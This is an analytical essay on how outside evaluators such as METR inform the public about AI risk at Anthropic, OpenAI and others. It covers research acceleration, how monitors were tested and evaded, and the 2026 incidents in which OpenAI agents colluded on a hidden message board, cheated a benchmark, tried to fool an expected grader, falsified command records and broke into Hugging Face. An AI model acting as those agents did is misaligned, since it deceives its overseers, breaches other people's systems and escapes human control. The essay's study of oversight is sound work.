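Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered February to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also judged, in retrospect, that the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons had been higher than it thought, because one of the classifiers that screen for such uses had had a gap for eleven months. No one at the company had noticed the gap, so an evaluator who had read only Anthropic's earlier documents could hardly have found it.

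In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was impressed by how much Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed in its risk report. He found the report moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic had not left out the most serious problems without saying so. An evaluator with the private version can check for such omissions, which outsiders can't do, and METR reviewed two sections of the report.

The first review, from October, covered misalignment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's argument that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of whatever remained. The argument covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2. Anthropic listed as one limitation that models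 may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also included a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an outside reviewer.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only the internal version of the report, so they could read arguments that the public could not but had no new data to test them with. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Readers got a second opinion from experts who had only slightly more information than the public, so this review probably reduced uncertainty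 less than any of the others.

The November review of the section on automated research was much more informative, because METR had extensive internal data as well as the private text. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its best task-based tests had begun to "saturate", or stop registering improvements.

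In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

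Somebody who read "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2, although nothing the company had said was false. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for the automation of research, which METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed. Anthropic had revised this threshold since the February report, so its verdicts in February and August weren't based on quite the same criterion.

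Of the five reviews, this one narrowed the information gap the most. METR made a statement from the private report public, so readers can judge whether Anthropic should have published it in August.

### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could escape the developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could consider unreleased models and internal monitoring, which developers had covered unevenly in documents about individual products. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, gives the assessment period as 16 February to 16 March.

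METR was concerned with "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to the same summary, METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made one very robust. The summary lists several findings that seem to lie behind this:

| Finding | What it bears on |
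|---|---|
| Agents could do tasks that take people two days or more, at the limit of what METR's tests can measure | Means |
| Agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, against about 90% for human experts | Means |
| METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment | Motive |
| 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating | Motive |
| Monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios | Opportunity |

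An agent could manage a small rogue deployment and still fail at a large one. If a monitor catches 80% of forbidden actions, an agent that needs only one such action escapes notice one time in five. An agent that needs five would escape notice about once in 3,000 attempts, assuming the monitor's chance of catching each action is independent of the others. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because an agent that found a blind spot could use it repeatedly.

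The best evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026). Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model would have had to plan where the monitors could see it, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

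Anthropic could have run this test itself and reported only the reassuring half of the results. METR published both halves, along with the reason for thinking that the reassuring half outweighs the other, so readers can see that the reassurance depends on the model being unable to plan without writing its plans down.

The report reduced outsiders' uncertainty about the industry's risk from rogue agents in early 2026, but it was much less useful for comparing the four companies. METR let them anonymise facts about themselves. Any participant could also withdraw silently, so readers don't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims. That may have been necessary to get four competitors into one study, but the worst things METR learned may not be in the report. The assessment also excluded "indirect undermining" of human control, which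 might include an agent doing subtly bad safety research.

### What outsiders knew about Anthropic's pace

METR's largest study of a single company assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Outsiders had been trying to work this out for months and disagreed widely.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day as a few years earlier. The company warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put the figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

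Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was more sceptical about another of Anthropic's figures, calling it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its employees work at four times their normal speed. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders also couldn't tell why Claude Mythos Preview had been such a large advance. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether Anthropic had just used more computing power than usual, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. But it found no reliable estimates of how much computing power recent models had used. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic tuned its models to its own internal benchmarks.

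### What METR saw

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Besides the benchmark scores, budgets and surveys already mentioned, Anthropic showed METR its records of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, its forecasts for a future model, its spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI did on its own. METR could also see which employees the company credited with particular advances. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the most about the subject met frequently with METR's staff.

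The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for information. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their scores. There is no sign that Anthropic altered any scores, but METR could have rerun one benchmark on one of these models and compared the result with the company's figure. A future evaluator should ask to do this.

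### One jump or a new trend

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The unreleased models affected this result mainly by showing whether the faster progress had lasted. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year. One forecaster thinks it jumped 6 points in April but otherwise kept rising at the old rate, while another thinks it has been rising by 20 points a year since the previous October. In April, the first expects a total gain of 11 points since October and the second expects 10, a difference too small to notice. By the next October, they expect 16 and 20, and a few more models might show which forecaster is right.

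Anthropic's public record was consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but the three newest internal models made a lasting change in trend look more likely. METR dated an unreleased model from when most employees could use it. Outsiders who watch only product launches don't have that date and may be a generation behind.

Anthropic had already published figures close to METR's. Mowshowitz says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks earlier, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval, the two estimates don't really conflict.

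The company's other figures look inconsistent with these until one checks what they measure:

| Figure | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Lines of code per engineer per day, with a few years earlier | Anthropic, June |
| Less than 2 times | Speed of research, with what it would be without AI | Anthropic's public risk report, August |
| Just below 2, possibly more | The same | Anthropic's private risk report, August |
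| 1.7 times | Growth in benchmark scores, with the earlier rate | Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 12 times | Employees' own output, with what it would be without AI | Informal staff polls, October |
| 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores, with the earlier rate | METR, November |

The 1.9 estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks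 less than its competitors do.

METR therefore considered the benchmarks alongside its other evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. It could be too low if growth had picked up again very recently, or if the index misses some of the models' practical effects. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with easily verified answers, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

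### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This added to public knowledge because outsiders had suspected that compute was the cause but could not check. They still have to rely on METR's word, but the claim is definite enough that Anthropic's staff or a later evaluator could contradict it.

METR was much less sure what had caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, and thought that other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on how much was due to AI, so more disclosure could not have settled the question in November.

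A headline that Anthropic is moving "twice as fast" doesn't by itself show that the company was wrong in August when it said AI had not yet doubled its pace, because the 80% estimate leaves part of the increase to other causes. If the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, those causes account for 0.2, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the current pace, the multiple runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. This calculation is rough and rests on a subjective guess, and METR also had the private indicator of 1.97.

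The staff polls gave a far larger number. Employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and on average they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and the company as a whole might not speed up as much as each employee does.

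The polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, which is spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. The project then takes about 54% as long as before, so it goes less than twice as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Many of those extra ideas were presumably worse than the ones people would have tried first.

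METR heard that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet working alone, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. An evaluator with only two weeks might have published one of those earlier views.

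### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

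According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

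His argument is persuasive for research techniques but weaker for an outline of the bottleneck analysis. The public badly needs to know whether the acceleration will continue, and a rival would gain little from reading, for example, that data is unlikely to run short at Anthropic within a year. The details of that analysis could still help a competitor decide where to invest. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic made a sensible choice about what to withhold without seeing the withheld material.

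METR conceded that its report did not achieve evidence transparency, and that the public would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders therefore mostly had to trust METR instead of the developer about the causes of the acceleration and its likely future.

METR's initial expectations and its disclosures give some reason to think this trust is well placed. METR initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research normally yields diminishing returns, so it was not confirming what it already believed. It also published disagreements within its team and alternative estimates as low as 1.1, which someone trying to cause alarm would have left out.

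Anthropic's interests are harder to infer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and a finding that its research had doubled in speed could both worry regulators and attract investors. The company might therefore have wanted METR to find either a large speedup or a small one. This is another reason to have the evaluator rerun some of the scores.

### How forecasters responded

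Mowshowitz said the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He changed his own expectations only slightly, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He judged Anthropic to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and said a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

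Other responses in his collection relied on different parts of the evidence. Peter Wildeford stressed the internal models' scores. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and estimated that Claude would lead the company's internal research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought after reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR officially claimed only that the July models had plausibly crossed it.

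These forecasters relied on METR's conclusions and the less sensitive part of its evidence. None could test whether the bottlenecks were really absent, the assumption on which an extrapolation to the end of 2027 most depends. The assessment raised sceptics' estimates but left a wide range of possible speedups. Before November, a well-informed sceptic could expect a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3, and afterwards METR's range was 1.3 to 3.

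Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to read METR's full report and learn whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would inform one government without giving the details to Anthropic's rivals, as long as nobody leaked them.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks, including where it stands against its scaling policy. Readers could compare that analysis with METR's table of withheld evidence to see whether Anthropic had released any of it. METR could notice a misleading omission more easily than most outsiders because it has read much of the underlying data, but it would have to explain the problem without revealing anything Anthropic had redacted.

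## How the public learned of the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, entered computer systems without permission. Most outsiders didn't know at first that anything had happened, whereas outsiders already knew what they wanted to find out when METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research. Before anyone could explain an incident, somebody had to notice it, work out whose agents were responsible, and tell the public.

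In the best-known case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut an intruder out of its systems on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not say when. According to OpenAI's technical report in August, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

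NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said they found their AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's agents had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also saw agents go beyond the limits of a test, but it was running that test itself.

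| Case | When it happened | How it came out | Delay | What an evaluator added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | 3 days from the end of the attack, and 8 days until the public knew whose agents they were | METR and Redwood Research explained the agents' conduct on 26 August |
| OpenAI agents' earlier message board | From 12 May | OpenAI described it on 5 August | 12 weeks | Very little, because it was mostly outside the agreed scope |
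| Australian government websites | June, California alleges | California's complaint listed it on 16 November, if it was not already public | At most five and a half months | No separate METR report |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | No separate METR report by late November |
| Meta | NPR gives no date | Meta disclosed it | Unknown | No separate METR report |
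| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Runs begun on 25 July | The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and had published a report by 26 August | Up to 9 days for OpenAI, and up to 32 for the public | The institute found the events itself |

The institute had an advantage in the last case because it had designed the test and could see what the agents did. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another developer's models. In the other cases, an evaluator would have needed the developer's records to see anything, and usually an invitation to get them.

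### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what evaluators can do once they have the records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and arrived at its offices that evening. They planned to stay until 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

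On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR could study how the attackers behaved but couldn't tell how many other agents knew about the attack and stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unsanctioned message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. With the larger set, METR could estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board had quickly joined in.

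The investigators also had a copy of the board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. The team first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of activity on the board, because many transcripts had small gaps. Other evaluators should copy this check, because it requires less trust than a developer's assurance that the records are complete. The check still depended on a copy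 of the board that OpenAI had also supplied.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI model has to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

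*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They could have submitted the codes for a perfect score. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and expected a second check, in which a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the code improperly. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

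METR's conclusions changed the public explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the models seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might just guard its answer keys more carefully. If it accepted METR's, it would also have reason to remove impossible tasks and watch for unexpected communication between agents.

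The agents were surprisingly well organised. During its active periods, one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

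In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified command records. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent use them to achieve anything larger. The agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader and only rarely about deceiving people. METR says it might have missed a more skilful falsification. An agent's own transcript is therefore less reliable evidence than a record that agents cannot access.

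### Using a participant to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each had two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The three investigators had six days and gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

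GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had powered the rest. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to private Hugging Face code and had given the change an innocent-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysing agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

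The analysing agents also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes but expect they missed others. They didn't notice the agents lying, though they couldn't rule it out.

Readers on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's model, and METR doesn't say in its report. Future investigators could have a different developer's model reread a random tenth of the transcripts, then publish how often the two models disagreed. Frequent disagreement would show where people needed to read the original transcripts, though agreement wouldn't prove that both models were right.

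The investigators couldn't experiment on the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. They could read the reasons the agents wrote down, but they couldn't give the same model solvable tasks to see whether it would still attack. METR's explanation of the motive is therefore well documented but untested.

### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

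OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI and the investigators left out METR's proposed questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were.

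Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR's 91-page report concentrates on the agents' collaboration, while OpenAI's 37-page report also covers the events before and after the attack. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* says that METR added details to what OpenAI had already presented about how the agents communicated. But most of what the public learned about OpenAI's own mistakes came from OpenAI.

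According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, investigators found that an internal system had been compromised and took it offline. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

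These admissions are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself, but they don't show that the list is complete. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but those advisers were working for OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess the company's response, so METR's report can't confirm OpenAI's account of how its staff acted.

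OpenAI admitted a lot and twice invited the investigators back for more data, so one LessWrong commenter went too far in comparing the investigation to a cover-up. Another commenter made a more persuasive complaint about its scope, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. An investigator with such access would have asked who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and what that person knew.

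OpenAI also limited what readers could see of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's wording to judge how deliberate the agents' misconduct was.

### What governments found out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered independently.

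The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, although the public heard it from the plaintiff. The attorney general's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Press accounts of the complaint don't define losing control, so the 80 could include serious break-ins as well as agents that briefly visited a forbidden website. An evaluator could help a great deal by sorting the cases by severity.

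California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. The charge about employees is especially sensitive after the October dismissals. No court has ruled on these allegations.

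OpenAI's fullest response is in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described OpenAI's efforts since the attack as "extensive and transparent", citing the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He has a point about other developers, but their incidents don't rebut the accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its own.

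The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. That is about the value of the computing credits METR used in its six days. A court could count violations quite differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits would matter much more.

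The lawsuit may also affect what developers disclose in future. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own published accounts, so a cautious lawyer at another company might advise publishing less. But the state also cites a lack of transparency, so saying nothing carries a legal risk too. A duty to report serious incidents, like the one New York will impose in January, would leave developers less choice about what to disclose.

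Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from the company.

Officials can demand records, but they can also misunderstand the technology. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The difference matters because a ban on releasing dangerous models wouldn't have prevented an attack during internal testing. Evaluators can correct such mistakes. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September.

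### Explaining known events and finding unknown ones

Each source had different information about the Hugging Face attack. The victim saw an intruder on its servers but did not know who had sent it. OpenAI could identify its own agents and reconstruct its staff's decisions. METR explained why the agents had acted as they did, and California obtained a count of other incidents. The press made this information easier to find and compare, but in the cases above it mostly reported what others had disclosed.

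Most of the evidence that evaluators are good at explaining known events comes from this one investigation, but it is strong. METR replaced a plausible but misleading account of the motive, measured how many agents had joined in, and told readers where its own analysis might be wrong. OpenAI might have published some of this anyway, but a company facing lawsuits would have had less reason to describe in detail how readily its agents joined an attack they recognised as unethical.

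The claim that evaluators rarely reveal unknown events has less support. In the three break-in cases where it is clear who made the first disclosure (Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta), it was not an outside evaluator. But even if evaluators normally came first in a third of such cases, there would be about a 30% chance that they came first in none of the three. The sample is also biased because it includes only events that somebody eventually disclosed.

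METR got employee-level access at Anthropic only in October, after all these incidents. Until then, evaluators mostly made short visits to answer an agreed question, so the cases provide little evidence of what an evaluator with continuous access to a developer's logs would find.

Other evidence suggests that evaluators can find hidden problems when that is their task. METR had already analysed 44 incidents of misalignment in its May report on four developers. METR says that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. These were faults in a safeguard rather than past break-ins, but a developer can fix such faults before an agent exploits them.

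NPR reports that since the Hugging Face attack, both OpenAI and outside researchers have found more cases of agents using websites, or contacting one another online, in ways the company did not intend. The outside researchers presumably relied on traces the agents had left on public sites. They did not need special access or OpenAI's approval to publish, but they would miss agents that left no public trace.

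METR's work at Anthropic should be a better test because it covers the company's incidents as well as its risks. METR does not seem to have published an investigation of Anthropic's own break-ins yet. No such report appears in its list of risk assessments from late October or its list of posts from late November. The November list is only weak evidence, though, because it also omits the Hugging Face report.

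METR wants all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An evaluator with a standing right to read OpenAI's log and publish a running total could have told the public, without a subpoena, how many times the company had lost control of its agents.

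## Whether better information leads developers and states to cooperate

A public count of how often OpenAI lost control of its agents would do little good if every developer read it and changed nothing. Keohane argued that institutions help self-interested parties cooperate by showing who keeps their word. This works only if the information leads the parties to expect that cheating would leave them worse off, and if they prefer an agreement to a race.

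### How often an evaluator has to catch a cheat

Suppose two developers agree to slow down, and an evaluator checks on both every three months. In each three-month round, a developer either restrains itself or secretly races ahead. The payoffs are invented:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Each developer values the next round at 80% of the current one. If the evaluator catches either of them racing, the agreement ends and both race from then on.

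If both always restrain themselves, each expects 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 and so on, which adds up to 15. Once the agreement has collapsed, each gets 1 instead of 3 in the first round, and the total falls to 5. A developer that races for one round gains 2. If the evaluator catches it, it loses 10 from the next round on, and that loss is worth 8 today. With a probability *q* of detection, the expected loss is 8*q*, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is at least 25%. The same threshold applies to a developer that plans to race every round until it is caught.

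An evaluator that misses three out of four cheats can therefore be good enough, provided it never accuses anyone falsely. If the evaluator wrongly accuses a developer in 10% of the rounds in which both are honest, and the agreement then collapses, the value of being honest, *V*, is 3 + 0.8(0.1 × 5 + 0.9*V*), or about 12.1. A developer that cheats now has less to lose, because the agreement is worth less and might have collapsed anyway. Restraint is worthwhile only if 0.8 × (*q* − 0.1) × 7.14 is at least 2, so the evaluator must catch at least 45% of cheats instead of 25%.

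With these payoffs, the detection threshold is 25% plus twice the rate of false accusations. Somebody choosing between two evaluators should therefore give up to two percentage points of detection to avoid one point of false accusations. If false accusations end the agreement in more than 37.5% of honest rounds, even an evaluator that catches every cheat can't sustain it.

The threshold depends on other assumptions too:

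| Change to the original example | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| False accusations in 10% of honest rounds | 45% |
| A lone racer gets 9 instead of 5 | 75% |
| The next round counts for half as much as this one | 100% |
| A lone racer gets more than 11 | No rate is high enough |

The last row is the most worrying for AI. A developer that expects a lead of a few months to settle the competition has little reason to care what happens after someone catches it cheating. Better evaluators can't solve this unless they catch the cheating before it produces the lead. The punishment is also probably harsher than a real one. Companies might renegotiate after a violation, which would weaken the deterrent but mean that a false alarm does less harm.

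In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, Kaplow (2022) argues that members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime are willing to comply only if others do. He argues that they are often unsure whether others are complying, and that the regime's record helps resolve that doubt.

### Tankers and rules that are easy to check

Until the 1950s, oil tankers routinely washed out their tanks with seawater and dumped the dirty water before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) reports that an average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way. Governments later adopted two kinds of rules against this dumping, and comparing how well they worked gives some of the best evidence on what makes parties comply with an agreement.

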